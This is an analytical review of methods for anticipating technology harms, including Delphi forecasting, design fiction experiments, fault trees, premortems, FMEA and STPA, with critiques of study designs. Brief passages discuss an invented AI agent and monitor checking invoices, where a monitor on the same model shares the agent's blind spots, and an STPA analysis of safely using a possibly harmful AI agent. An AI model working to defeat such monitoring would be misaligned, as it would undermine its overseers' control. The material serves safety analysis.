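In 1997 the same people also estimated the chance of nuclear war within ten years. The nuclear specialists put it at 5% and the others at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. For dangers like this, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If a catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who had said 1% scores 4.61 and one who had said 5% scores 3.00, where lower is better. Their Brier scores would be much closer, at 0.98 and 0.90. The logarithmic score therefore gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a disaster. Until one occurs, though, the forecaster who said 1% still scores better under either rule.

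### Did the method make the difference?

These results can't show that Delphi, or any other procedure, made the forecasts accurate, because nobody asked similar experts about the same items without it. The available comparison doesn't favour Delphi. Japan's Delphi surveys scored about 70%, counting partial successes. Kahn and Wiener's list, which the two compiled without such a survey, scores 74%, counting Hines's near misses as hits. The topics differed, and "close" is not quite the same standard as "partly realised", but the comparison shows no sign of a large benefit from Delphi's extra rounds.

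Tetlock's forecasters did not answer in rounds. They gave quick private answers, spending about a minute per country, and a plain average of enough of them beat the frequency rule at every horizon, on both subjects. Knowledge of the subject and averaging may therefore explain most of what the successful panels achieved. Choice of topic must explain some of it too, since a list of things that laboratories are already working on will score well whoever writes it. Japan's record is also harder to interpret because a government that asks experts what matters may then fund it, making their forecasts more likely to come true. Gordon and Helmer doubted that their own forecasts could change history in this way, but their study was not run by a government ministry.

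Even within one exercise, the effect of feedback is hard to isolate. RAND's science panel estimated when people would widely use drugs to change their personality, and the median went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Over those rounds the panellists saw each other's answers, but the question was also reworded and some of the panel's members changed. Gordon and Helmer admitted that they could not tell which of these had moved the date.

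Old surveys could still provide a better test. Japan's organisers collected expected dates for thousands of topics in two rounds. Where the actual date can be established, an evaluator could check whether the second-round median was closer to it than the first-round median. This would show whether the second round improved experts' forecasts about real technologies, though not whether any improvement came from feedback or simply from reconsidering.

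### A device and the ways it fails

An invention's effects on people seem harder to forecast than the invention itself. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology. Specialists in a field did no better than anyone else.

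Panels miss hazards partly because of what they are asked to list. Gordon and Helmer's science panel listed inventions that the world needed, and people thinking about what they want will not list many accidents. Two of the 25 items on the automation panel's final list, lost office jobs and centralised wiretapping, describe harm. None describes a machine that breaks down, makes a wrong decision or lets in a thief, although the list includes automatic decisions by management, automated diagnosis and self-driving cars. For one of Japan's topics from 1992, the panel expected better checking methods to eliminate errors from large software by 2009, which the assessors marked as not realised.

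Gordon and Helmer did try to infer dangers from the predicted technologies. They took 19 items from the other panels and wrote a possible military implication next to each. Some were sensible, such as more secure command of forces through communications satellites. But for the contraceptive pill, they suggested that a country might secretly put it into an enemy's water supply. An invention can be misused or go wrong in many ways, and which ones matter depends on details that a forecast of its arrival leaves out, such as how many people will rely on it, what they will connect it to and who will gain by attacking it.

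The automation panel expected that by the late 1970s shops would have a direct electronic link to banks for checking credit and recording sales. That was a good forecast, and a banker who believed it could have budgeted for the equipment. But to prepare for card fraud, the banker would have needed to consider what a thief could do with such a link, and nobody had asked the panel about that.

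## Do design fiction and other speculative design methods reveal harms that people would otherwise miss?

RAND's automation panel predicted that shops would have a direct link to the bank, but nobody asked its members how a thief might use such a link. Speculative designers ask what could go wrong for the people who live with a technology. In one small experiment, people who read or discussed stories about an AI health product named more kinds of harm than people who did neither. But the extra harms may have come from the stories themselves, and nobody has checked whether those harms occur.

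### From a story to a list of harms

Mauri, Bozzon and Colombo (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Design Futures Processes for Ethical Reflection on Technologies*, reviewed 32 published cases that used speculative design, design fiction or a related method to think about the ethics of a technology. Most were workshops of a few hours. Organisers often start by studying the technology. Then they or the participants create something from an imagined future, the participants explore and discuss it, and someone lists the concerns raised. Creating something was the only stage that all 32 cases included.

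*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how this works with a story about a university that uses a product called MoodCapture. The product estimates a student's risk of depression from camera footage of their face just before a video call with a therapist. Jordan, a high-achieving Southeast Asian student, is having suicidal thoughts but keeps smiling, and MoodCapture gives her a low score. The therapist trusts the score, skips the questions about suicide and offers tips on time management. Jordan feels unseen and stops going to therapy.

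The organiser then asks who else the product would affect. In this invented discussion, the group works through the story person by person.

| Who is affected | What the group notices | Harm for the list |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | The low score gave the therapist a reason not to ask | A suicidal patient gets no help |
| The therapist | Overruling a low score takes time and needs explaining | Clinicians stop using their own judgement |
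| Students who have learned to hide distress | Their faces look calm to the software | The product works worse for some groups than others |
| A student with partial facial paralysis | The software may read a still face as sadness | False alarms and unwanted interventions |
| A flatmate in the background | The camera starts before the call does | The product records someone who never agreed to it |

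An engineer could have written "the model misses some cases" without a story. But the first harm also depends on a therapist who stops asking, and the last on when the camera starts. Such details are easier to notice when there is a scene to look at. (Organisers can also use a futures wheel, a diagram that branches from one event to its consequences, or software that suggests harms.)

The group might instead get an object, such as a mock-up of the therapist's screen. In Mauri and colleagues' review, studies that produced objects more often identified specific risks such as bias or loss of privacy, while studies that produced scenarios more often identified wider social implications or conflicts of values. This correlation doesn't show that the method caused the difference, because researchers who were already worried about privacy may have been more inclined to make an object.

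Experiential futures add a setting that people can step into. *History-grounded Design Speculation as a Method for AI Impact Anticipation* (Lupetti, Van Der Maden et al., 2025) describes VerifAI, a cardboard passport checker that students built at a summer school. The traveller puts a hand in a slot and answers personal questions in public while staring into a large camera. A screen turns red if the traveller looks away, and a hidden operator decides whether to grant access. People can learn from a written description that the machine treats hesitation as a sign of lying, but those who stand in front of it may also notice how hard it is not to hesitate. If visitors had to make decisions as the border guard, the exercise would become a role-play.

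### Forty-five people and 17 kinds of harm

Zhao and colleagues recruited 45 people, mostly students and professionals in computing, and randomly assigned 15 to each of three groups. After a short tutorial, everyone filled in part of a model card, a document that describes what an AI system is for and how it might help or harm people. Each person had to write at least two good and two bad uses.

The first group went straight from the tutorial to the task. The second read two short stories about an AI health product, one where it helped and one where it did harm. The third explored such stories for about 15 minutes in an online discussion with a moderator and two experts, all played by a language model. Two coders then sorted the harms people wrote down into types, such as stereotyping, economic loss and privacy violations.

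The researchers measured how widely the answers were spread with Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $k$ is the number of types and $p_i$ is the share of answers in type $i$. Suppose a group names eight harms. If all eight concern privacy, the entropy is 0. If four concern privacy, two bias, one cost and one delay, the entropy is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.125 \times 3 + 0.125 \times 3 = 1.75$. If two harms fall under each of the four types, the entropy is 2, the maximum for four types. The maximum for $k$ types is $\log_2 k$, or about 4.09 for 17 types.

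An entropy of $H$ corresponds to $2^H$ equally common types, which is easier to picture. The last row of the table gives $2^H$, calculated from the reported entropies.

| | No stories | Read stories | Discussed stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms written down | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types named | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share in the three commonest types | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| Entropy | 2.33 | 2.93 | 3.70 |
| Equally common types with the same entropy | 5.0 | 7.6 | 13.0 |

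The three most common types of harm in every group were reduced well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and privacy violations. Seven types, including cultural harms and economic loss, came up only in the discussion group. All three groups wrote down about the same number of harms, so longer lists don't explain the discussion group's wider range.

The discussion group identified all 17 types of harm that anyone in the study named, but the researchers' own classification lists 21, including environmental harm, which nobody mentioned.

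The published significance tests are also unusable. They include a t value of 686 for the difference between the first and third groups, which 45 people could hardly produce. The researchers probably drew thousands of random resamples from their data and counted each as a new observation. A rough calculation that treats every written harm as independent gives a t value of about 8. That is still too high, because each person wrote four or five harms, but the difference is probably not due to chance.

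### Did the stories supply the answers?

The stories themselves described harms. Zhao and colleagues instructed the language model that wrote the underlying scenarios to include unfair or stereotyped predictions, missing consent and use beyond the intended purpose. Someone who had just read about Jordan could easily write that the software may misread people from some cultures. Among people who only read stories, the number of harms classed as stereotyping rose from two to seven. In the discussion group, the study's software also offered hints and "what if" questions about bias and misuse.

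A second part of the study makes copying look more likely. The researchers repeated the experiment with 150 participants simulated by a language model and found the same pattern, with entropies of 1.84, 2.21 and 3.16. They regard this as support for their result, but the simulated discussion group had been given a debate that covered cultural bias. That group named cultural harms 34 times, while the other two never mentioned them. This looks more like repetition of the debate than wider imagination.

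For a developer trying to cover more harms, it doesn't matter who thought of a harm as long as it ends up in the document. But the credit for identifying it belongs to the person or tool that wrote it into the story, and a plain list of the same harms might have worked as well in less time. A fair test would give one group that list instead of the story.

The experiment also had no group that discussed the product without a story. Discussion produced the largest gain, and discussion with the same simulated experts might have produced most of it even without a story. Sessions also differed in length, taking 30 to 45 minutes without stories and 45 to 55 minutes with discussion. Both story groups saw five extra slides on using stories to think about harm.

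The sorting of answers into types is another weak point. The coders' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With this distribution of answers, coders who guessed would agree about 15% of the time, so a kappa of 0.44 means that they agreed on only about half of the harms. This isn't surprising when "alienation" and "alienating social groups" are separate types. Four of the discussion group's 17 types contain only one answer each, so a few different decisions by the coders would have changed the number of types.

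Entropy is highest when every type of harm gets equal attention, but real harms are unlikely to be equally common, so even a perfectly measured entropy would be little evidence that people had named the right ones. Since the lists were about equally long, the discussion group covered rarer types by writing less about common ones, and the number of privacy violations it listed fell from 14 to 8. If privacy turns out to be the main problem with these products, the narrower list was the better guide. Answers about benefits also became more varied in much the same way, so the stories seem to have broadened people's thinking in general rather than made them specifically better at finding harms.

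Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the breadth of the harms, not whether they were plausible or serious, and that most of their participants had technical backgrounds. Patients might have named other harms without a story, which would leave less for a story to add. Some of the harms that the researchers quote from the story groups were already well known. One person mentioned hiring software that discriminates against women, and another mentioned sexual deepfakes. Neither concerns the health products in the experiment.

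### What happens inside a workshop

*I Beg to Differ* (Cheon, Sher and colleagues, 2019) records how participants developed their design fictions, whereas most studies of design fiction report what participants made. Its five workshops, each about two and a half hours long, involved 25 students in all, from fields such as design, engineering and the humanities. Each student wrote a short story about living with a robot shared by a whole neighbourhood, then modelled part of the story in Play-Doh and wire. Pairs or groups of three then wrote a new story and built a new model together.

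The researchers had hoped for lively arguments about values but got what they call "soft conflicts", which were brief, friendly disagreements. Students settled the practical ones easily. One pair couldn't agree on wheels or legs, so they designed a large robot on wheels that carried small ones with legs. Students left disagreements about values unresolved. When one student suggested that people could vent their frustration by beating a robot, another objected, and the group dropped the subject. Another group didn't decide whether delivery robots should serve everybody or only some people. None of these disagreements about values showed in the final models.

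An organiser who used such a workshop to look for harms and collected only the final products would have missed the most useful material. The students may have been reluctant to criticise an idea that a classmate had just made up. They also had nothing at stake, and Cheon and colleagues suggest inviting people with a stake, such as engineers or likely users.

Building things did help people think about how a robot would physically work. A student said that she didn't need to think about how a flying robot would fly while writing about it, but people working with modelling clay had to consider such questions. In one pair designing a gym robot, one person suggested that it could help with weight training. The other objected that users would get hurt more often, and they realised that this was because the robot would be made of metal. The example is small, but a safety engineer would want to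 hear about this kind of hazard. It is unknown whether an ordinary design meeting would have found it too, and Cheon and colleagues call for a comparison with workshops that don't use fiction.

### Starting from an older technology

Lupetti and colleagues think speculative designers focus too much on the future. They propose that designers begin with a real historical case, because many of the problems people now have with AI, such as discrimination and lost jobs, also came with earlier technologies.

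In a September 2024 exercise in Turin, 14 master's students visited a museum devoted to Cesare Lombroso, a nineteenth-century physician who believed he could recognise born criminals by features such as the shape of the skull. They spent the rest of the week designing AI products that judge people by appearance or behaviour. One product, the Italianometer, scores applicants for citizenship on how Italian their gestures and facial expressions are.

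Using a historical case is somewhat like starting a forecast from a base rate, since both make people look at what has happened before. A historical case may also help people anticipate harms that nobody has yet seen from AI, if it resembles them in the right way. Lombroso's measurements were careful, but the theory behind them was wrong, and software that infers character from faces could fail for the same reason, however accurate its cameras become.

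However, the summer school is weak evidence that this works. Of the 13 students who answered a questionnaire, 10 saw some value in the museum visit, but several struggled to connect it with AI until the teachers explained the link. The teachers had also chosen Lombroso partly because critics of AI had already made the comparison, so the students did not have to discover the objection themselves. A harder test would give students several old technologies, without hints, and see which dangers of a new product they found. Lupetti and colleagues leave largely open whether history improves anticipation.

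### Staged futures and controlled trials

Controlled studies of experiential futures are scarce, and the closest ones measure whether an experience moves people, not whether it helps them foresee harm. The case for staging futures is that people can imagine a future without feeling what it would be like. Futurists call this gap the "experiential gulf", according to *Experiential futures through immersive design fiction*. *Turning Foresight Inside Out* (Candy and Kornet, 2019) gives organisers a procedure for working with diverse participants to make people's images of the future more concrete, but it does not test the results.

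One large trial comes fairly close to testing this. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 1,654 American parents a factual report on the climate, a letter from an unnamed person in the future, or a letter that seemed to come from their own future child. The preregistered trial tested whether the letters made parents more engaged with climate action. It didn't test whether the letters helped parents identify new harms, because the researchers had chosen the danger themselves.

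The emotional effect of speculative design can also be a drawback. ISPR's *Study* (2025) describes a Swiss experiment on an invented referendum, in which some people read about the proposal and others experienced it in virtual reality. Virtual reality could change how people voted, sometimes regardless of the arguments. If a staged future has the same effect, visitors may leave convinced of whichever harm the designers chose. Detailed scenarios have the same problem, but it may be stronger here.

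In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose better trials, in which researchers would simulate a future technology, randomly assign people to different versions of it, and measure what they think and do. They suspect that experimenters have avoided such work because its validity is easy to attack. For example, a person who knows that the passport checker is cardboard may not behave as they would at a real border. That objection is less serious if the aim is only to list harms. Researchers could send half the participants through VerifAI and give the rest the same facts on paper. Coders who don't know which group is which could then count the different harms that each person names.

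### Whose future, and whose plot?

Critics of speculative design often begin with its loose definitions. Cardenas Cordova and colleagues point out that these let a researcher call almost any process speculative. Of the studies above, one used very short stories written by a language model, another used Play-Doh, and a third took a week and included a museum, so a good result for one is little evidence that the others work. Defenders value this flexibility because it lets designers adapt to each subject. Designers could keep that flexibility and still publish their materials and procedure in full, as Zhao and colleagues largely did.

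Published cases also probably make the method look more effective than it is. Mauri and colleagues included only papers that aimed at ethical reflection and had at least one citation. Workshops that produced no interesting ideas are unlikely to appear in such a collection.

Another criticism is that designers' own standpoint can limit whom they include in their stories. A designer who has never been refused entry at a border may not think of a passport checker. Cardenas Cordova and colleagues cite the complaint that designers address "first-world problems" and show their work to privileged audiences in places like New York's Museum of Modern Art. They also cite the designer James Auger's reply that tangible objects open up debates about technology to more people. An object may well be easier to understand than a technical report, but that doesn't help people who never see it or whose problems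 it leaves out.

The more convincing reply is to have participants imagine the future themselves. In Mauri and colleagues' review, participants who created the stories or objects usually also identified the ethical problems, so researchers did not have to extract them afterwards. *Hopeful Failure* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with ten Black American participants in two 90-minute online workshops. Different people wrote the beginning, climax and ending of each story, and each could see only part of what the others had written.

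The organisers asked for a world in which AI and society live in harmony, but the participants kept writing about breakdowns. In one story, a woman relies on smart glasses to translate, but the glasses fail because they can't pick up another person's tone and accent. In another, a student is helpless when an AI assistant malfunctions, and in a third, a government forces people to have AI in their brains. Afterwards, one participant compared the failed translation with people not understanding her dialect. Another worried that if AI leaves out a small language, its speakers may switch to English and the language may decline.

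None of the 62 harms from Zhao and colleagues' first group fell under cultural harms or the erasure of social groups, so a group of mostly technical people can easily miss such concerns. This is probably the best argument for speculative design with wider participation. But the evidence doesn't separate the effect of the fiction from the effect of inviting different people. Basoah and colleagues had no comparison group, and they began by reminding participants of an earlier session about AI and the way Black Americans speak. The same ten people might have raised the dialect problem if asked what worried them about AI.

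The stories also resemble films. One of Basoah's participants said she could hardly think of a film in which technology has only good effects, and one of Cheon's students wrote about a private investigator who hunts rogue robots. The less dramatic stories stayed close to the present. One pair's robot of the future combined a robot vacuum cleaner with a voice assistant and could fly. Cheon and colleagues explain this closeness with a principle from literary theory that people imagine a fictional world to be as similar as possible to the one they know.

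People who borrow from films and from their own lives can still point out harms that are already under way, since a developer may have overlooked even a familiar problem such as a misunderstood dialect. The borrowing is a much more serious defect when no AI system has yet shown the failure, because people will tend to miss whatever appears in neither source. The story about the glasses at least gives developers something to check before release. They can play the product recordings of people with different accents and count its mistakes.

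## Do methods for listing failures find the ones that matter?

Engineers who build reactors and aircraft look for failures with set procedures that examine a system part by part or step by step. In experiments, such procedures have usually produced longer lists of failures, and one of them, the premortem, may also produce better lists. But people who work from a list rarely notice what it leaves out, and two teams analysing the same process can find quite different failures.

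### The branches nobody missed

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from one failure at the top and branches down into the events that could cause it. Where any one of several causes is enough, the analyst joins them with an OR gate. Where all of them have to happen together, the analyst uses an AND gate. If the causes are independent, the probabilities for two of them are

$$P_{\text{OR}} = 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad P_{\text{AND}} = p_1 p_2$$

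Suppose a bank that uses an AI agent to check invoices wants to know how often it will pay a forged one. In this invented example, the agent accepts 5% of forgeries. A separate monitor misses 10% of forgeries when it is running and is out of service 1% of the time, so it fails with probability $1 - 0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.109$. The bank pays a forgery only if both the agent and the monitor fail, which happens with probability $0.05 \times 0.109$, or about 0.5%.

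This estimate could be much too low even if the arithmetic is right. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agent, it may miss every forgery that the agent misses, which would raise the total to 5%. The analyst may also have left out a branch. If fraudsters can also approve the payment themselves with a stolen staff password, and succeed 1% of the time, the total is about 1.5%, nearly three times the original figure.

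*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) tested whether people notice when branches are missing from a fault tree. Students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems", and estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each. Other students saw the tree with three of the six main branches removed. If this second group had noticed the gap, they would have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures for the students and for a group of professional mechanics.

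| Who saw which tree | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 7.8% | – |
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students who saw the first pruned tree moved only about 16% of the missing share into "all other problems" and gave the rest to the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw pruned trees also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. An incomplete list of AI failures could therefore make a system look safer than it is and lead testers to look in the wrong places.

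Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, almost as insensitive as the students. That seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share, though there were only 29 of them. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by a pruned tree but still didn't fully correct for it.

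Part of the effect has a more innocent explanation. Someone who sees no branch for the starting system may file a dead starter motor under "battery", and can reasonably assume that whoever drew the diagram included the main causes. The "correct" shares are also only other people's estimates from the full tree, not repair records. But a safety team that relies on a printed checklist can still overlook missing causes, since it will make the same reasonable assumption about whoever wrote the checklist.

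Experts who draw their own trees also leave things out, and Slovic and colleagues list several cases. Designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because nobody had kept their control cables apart. An analyst who had multiplied the five systems' small failure probabilities at an AND gate would have got a tiny number that was wrong for the same reason as the bank's 0.5%.

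### Assuming that the project has failed

A premortem is meant to add missing items to the list before anyone relies on it. In *The premortem*, Collins sets out the usual procedure, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007. After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone privately writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They read the reasons out one at a time, starting with the project manager, until none are left. The manager then reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

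Klein supported the method with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. People gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might happen. Klein wrote that imagining the event had happened raised people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons by 30%, but Collins points out that the experimenters never assessed the quality of the reasons. The additional reasons may not have been worth acting on.

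A 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, which Collins describes, did assess the quality of the risks teams found. The researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either the premortem or brainstorming. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Senior academics who didn't know which method a team had used scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. Premortem teams came up with more risks that scored above 70 on both.

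The torpedo plan was based on a real project, so the judges could also check which teams had named the serious problems that its original planners missed. Premortem teams did better at this too. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring coverage, because it compared the teams' answers with problems that had really occurred. But it used only one project, and 101 people make only about 20 teams. Klein's procedure also has everyone write alone before anyone speaks, which by itself tends to produce more ideas than open discussion. A third group that wrote alone about what *might* go wrong would show whether telling people that the plan has failed adds anything.

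Most other tests have measured confidence. Collins cites an experiment in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. Those who did a premortem lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as those who listed its drawbacks. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar drop among 53 students who assessed a university's response to a security breach. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups did no better or worse than individuals, though a sample that small could miss a useful difference. Keysor and colleagues conclude that the technique improves idea generation, but their results cover only confidence and how well the students felt they understood the plan.

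Planners tend to be overconfident, so lowering their confidence is often an improvement, but it may not lead them to act. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot in which 2,345 people in all predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem made people less confident, but no more likely than the comparison groups to do anything to improve their results. It also made them blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. These people were working alone on small personal tasks, so a project team with a manager who has to revise the plan may behave differently. Still, an AI developer's premortem could list hackers, careless customers and slow regulators but omit the developer's own rushed testing. To reduce that risk, an organiser could ask for at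 least half the reasons to be things the team controls.

### Two teams, one process

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team maps a process and works out how each step could fail, what would cause the failure and what would follow. The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first. Many hospitals use FMEA to make the handling of medicines safer.

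If the procedure finds the failures that matter, two competent teams should find roughly the same ones. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009) tested this in *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* by having two hospital teams separately analyse the use of the same two antibiotics. Only a small minority of the failures appeared on both lists, and the teams also scored the failures differently, so they would have fixed different things first. Two teams are too few to show how much such lists normally differ, but the result does show that a hospital cannot treat its list as complete.

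The overlap between two lists can be used to estimate how much both teams missed, with a method that biologists use to count fish. In an invented example, each team lists 30 failures and 10 are on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 30, which suggests that it finds about a third of whatever is there to be found. Its own 30 would then be a third of the total:

$$N \approx \frac{30 \times 30}{10} = 90$$

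Together the teams named 50 different failures, so about 40 remain. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that a failure one team finds is no easier than average for the other to find, but both teams will find the obvious ones. However, if the teams describe the same failure in different words, their lists will seem to overlap less than they do, which makes the estimate too high. The estimate is rough, but a developer needs only a second team to get it, and it is much better than the impression of completeness that a single list gives.

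The scoring can also lead a team that works down the ranking to deal with a nuisance before a severe failure. A failure with a severity of 10 that is rare (2) and easy to detect (2) scores 40, while a nuisance with a severity of 4 that happens more often (5) and is a little harder to detect (3) scores 60. For AI failures that nobody has yet seen, the frequency score is a guess, and a team that guesses low can push a catastrophe to the bottom of the list.

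### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Fault trees and FMEA mostly look for parts or steps that fail. Thomas's teaching slides, *Reliability and System Risk Analysis Workshop*, define reliability as the probability that a component or system performs its specified function. But an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification, if the specification was wrong or the components work badly together. System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is meant to find such cases.

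Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. For each control action, they ask how it could be unsafe. In the bank, one control action is the monitor freezing a customer's payments.

| How the action could be unsafe | At the bank |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it when needed | The monitor lets a fraud continue |
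| The controller takes it when it does harm | The monitor freezes a hospital's wages over a false alarm |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The freeze comes after the money has gone |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The freeze ends while the fraudster still has access |

Finally, the analysts work out how each of these could happen. The monitor might freeze the hospital's wages with no fault in its software, because nobody told it that wages go out in one large batch.

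Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to software that generates images from text and found social and ethical hazards as well as technical ones. Many of the hazards lay in how models, users and development teams interacted rather than in any one model. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) started from a published argument that a developer could safely use an AI agent even if the agent was trying to cause harm. He derived a list of unsafe control actions from that argument and concluded that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss.

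That conclusion is plausible, since the table's second row is easy to overlook if one thinks only about fraud. But neither study had another team analyse the same system without a set procedure, so they show that STPA finds hazards, not that it finds more or better ones. STPA should help with unprecedented failures, because the analyst asks the same four questions about every control action, whether or not anything has ever gone wrong there. But the analyst still has to draw the controllers, and if the drawing leaves out the stolen staff password, asking the four questions won't uncover it.

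### A companion and a kidney

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports a rare experiment on AI harms with a control condition. In it, 54 people took part in ten workshops of four to seven people. Six workshops considered a chatbot for companionship and emotional support, and four considered a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Each team listed benefits and risks, then proposed remedies. Half the teams could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4.1, which gave hints, grouped ideas and looked up real incidents.

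Some teams used a futures wheel. The organiser writes a development in the middle of a board, in this case that companion chatbots have become mainstream, and asks what happens next. Answers that everyone finds plausible form the first ring. The team then asks the same question about each of those answers to make a second ring, and repeats the step for a third. For the bank, an invented chain might run from "agents pay most bills" to "customers stop reading invoices" to "fraudsters switch to thousands of tiny forgeries". Other teams used empathy mapping. They chose two people the system affects, one they could relate to and one they couldn't, and wrote down what each person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. A third set of teams had a blank board.

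Five raters, recruited online from people in legal or AI engineering jobs, scored every item. Govers and colleagues write that the structured methods had a clear advantage over free discussion, so they dropped free discussion from the kidney workshops. The appendix gives the average scores for risks, with plausibility and severity rated from 1 to 5 and novelty from 1 to 3.

| System and method | Risks | Plausibility | Severity | Novelty |
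|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, free discussion | 67 | 3.72 | 3.34 | 1.79 |
| Chatbot, wheel, first ring | 33 | 3.69 | 3.40 | 1.83 |
| Chatbot, wheel, second ring | 50 | 3.55 | 3.44 | 1.71 |
| Chatbot, wheel, third ring | 28 | 3.32 | 3.46 | 1.80 |
| Chatbot, empathy mapping | 78 | 4.03 | 3.61 | 1.90 |
| Kidney, wheel, first ring | 14 | 3.79 | 3.95 | 1.93 |
| Kidney, wheel, second ring | 14 | 3.68 | 3.88 | 1.89 |
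| Kidney, wheel, third ring | 6 | 2.72 | 3.52 | 1.84 |
| Kidney, empathy mapping | 54 | 3.71 | 3.30 | 1.66 |

These figures support the claim for empathy mapping but not for the wheel. The risks from free discussion were more plausible than those from any ring of the wheel, and about as novel. The wheel's risks were slightly more severe, by about a tenth of a point. For the kidney system, the two structured methods changed places, and empathy mapping produced the less severe and less novel risks. (The wheel's chatbot total of 111 doesn't show that it produces longer lists, because the appendix seems to include earlier workshops that the researchers held to design the assistant.)

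A simpler explanation for such reversals is that the teams differed. In the ten workshops, only one team worked on each combination of system, method and AI help. If the team that did empathy mapping on the chatbot included someone good at spotting risks, the method would look better than it is. The statistical model has terms for the method and for AI help but none for the team, so it treats dozens of ideas from one conversation as if they came from unconnected people. Many of the paper's results have p values below .001, but leaving out the team makes differences look much more certain than they are.

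The comparison between teams with and without AI help is a little stronger, because it has three chatbot teams on each side. But there are only 20 ways to pick three teams out of six, so even if all three teams with AI had beaten all three without it, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time. For the kidney system, with two teams on each side, the figure is 33%.

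The chatbot teams that had AI help listed 96 risks, and those without it listed 80. Raters found the risks from the AI-assisted teams more plausible (3.86 against 3.56) and more severe (3.56 against 3.30), but no more novel. For the kidney system, plausibility and severity hardly differed between teams with and without AI. Govers and colleagues say that AI help raised the total number of benefits, risks and remedies for that system by 22%, but the counts in their table, 138 against 98, give 41%. The kidney teams with AI had 14 members in total, and those without it had 11, which may explain a good part of the increase.

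A high plausibility score is also an odd goal for a method meant to anticipate surprises. The raters judged whether a harm could happen, and nobody has checked which ones did. People find a harm plausible partly because they have heard of something like it, so an accurate warning about an unfamiliar failure might well get a low score. Such a warning would most likely be in the wheel's third ring, where plausibility was lowest. That ring would probably also contain the most nonsense, since every additional step makes a chain less likely, and these ratings can't distinguish accurate warnings from nonsense.

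The effect on the participants is less encouraging. Chatbot teams with AI help were less anxious afterwards, more confident in their ability to assess risks and more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend. A premortem is supposed to do roughly the opposite. The teams may have been calmer because they had found good remedies, and the raters did judge their remedies more effective. But one participant said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said", and a team reassured by a long list may overlook what it leaves out, as the students with the pruned tree did.

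### Software that suggests harms

Developers may not hold a workshop at all. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who built prototypes by writing instructions for a language model. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI said that they usually thought about possible harms while doing so. The researchers then built Farsight, a tool that works inside the window where the developer writes the instructions. It shows news reports of related incidents and uses a language model to suggest uses, people who might be affected, and harms. The developer can edit these suggestions or add to them.

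In a test with 42 people who build such prototypes, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight. They also paid more attention to users and less to the model itself. The improvement is more impressive than a longer list produced with the tool would be, because it suggests that participants learned something. But they may partly have been repeating harms they had just read, as in the experiment with stories about health products.

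Several other tools followed, including ExploreGen and RiskRAG, both from 2025. Govers and colleagues reviewed eight studies of such tools and found that all the tools help individuals rather than teams in discussion. They also found no published test of whether AI improves the results of commercial foresight software that combines a futures wheel with AI suggestions.

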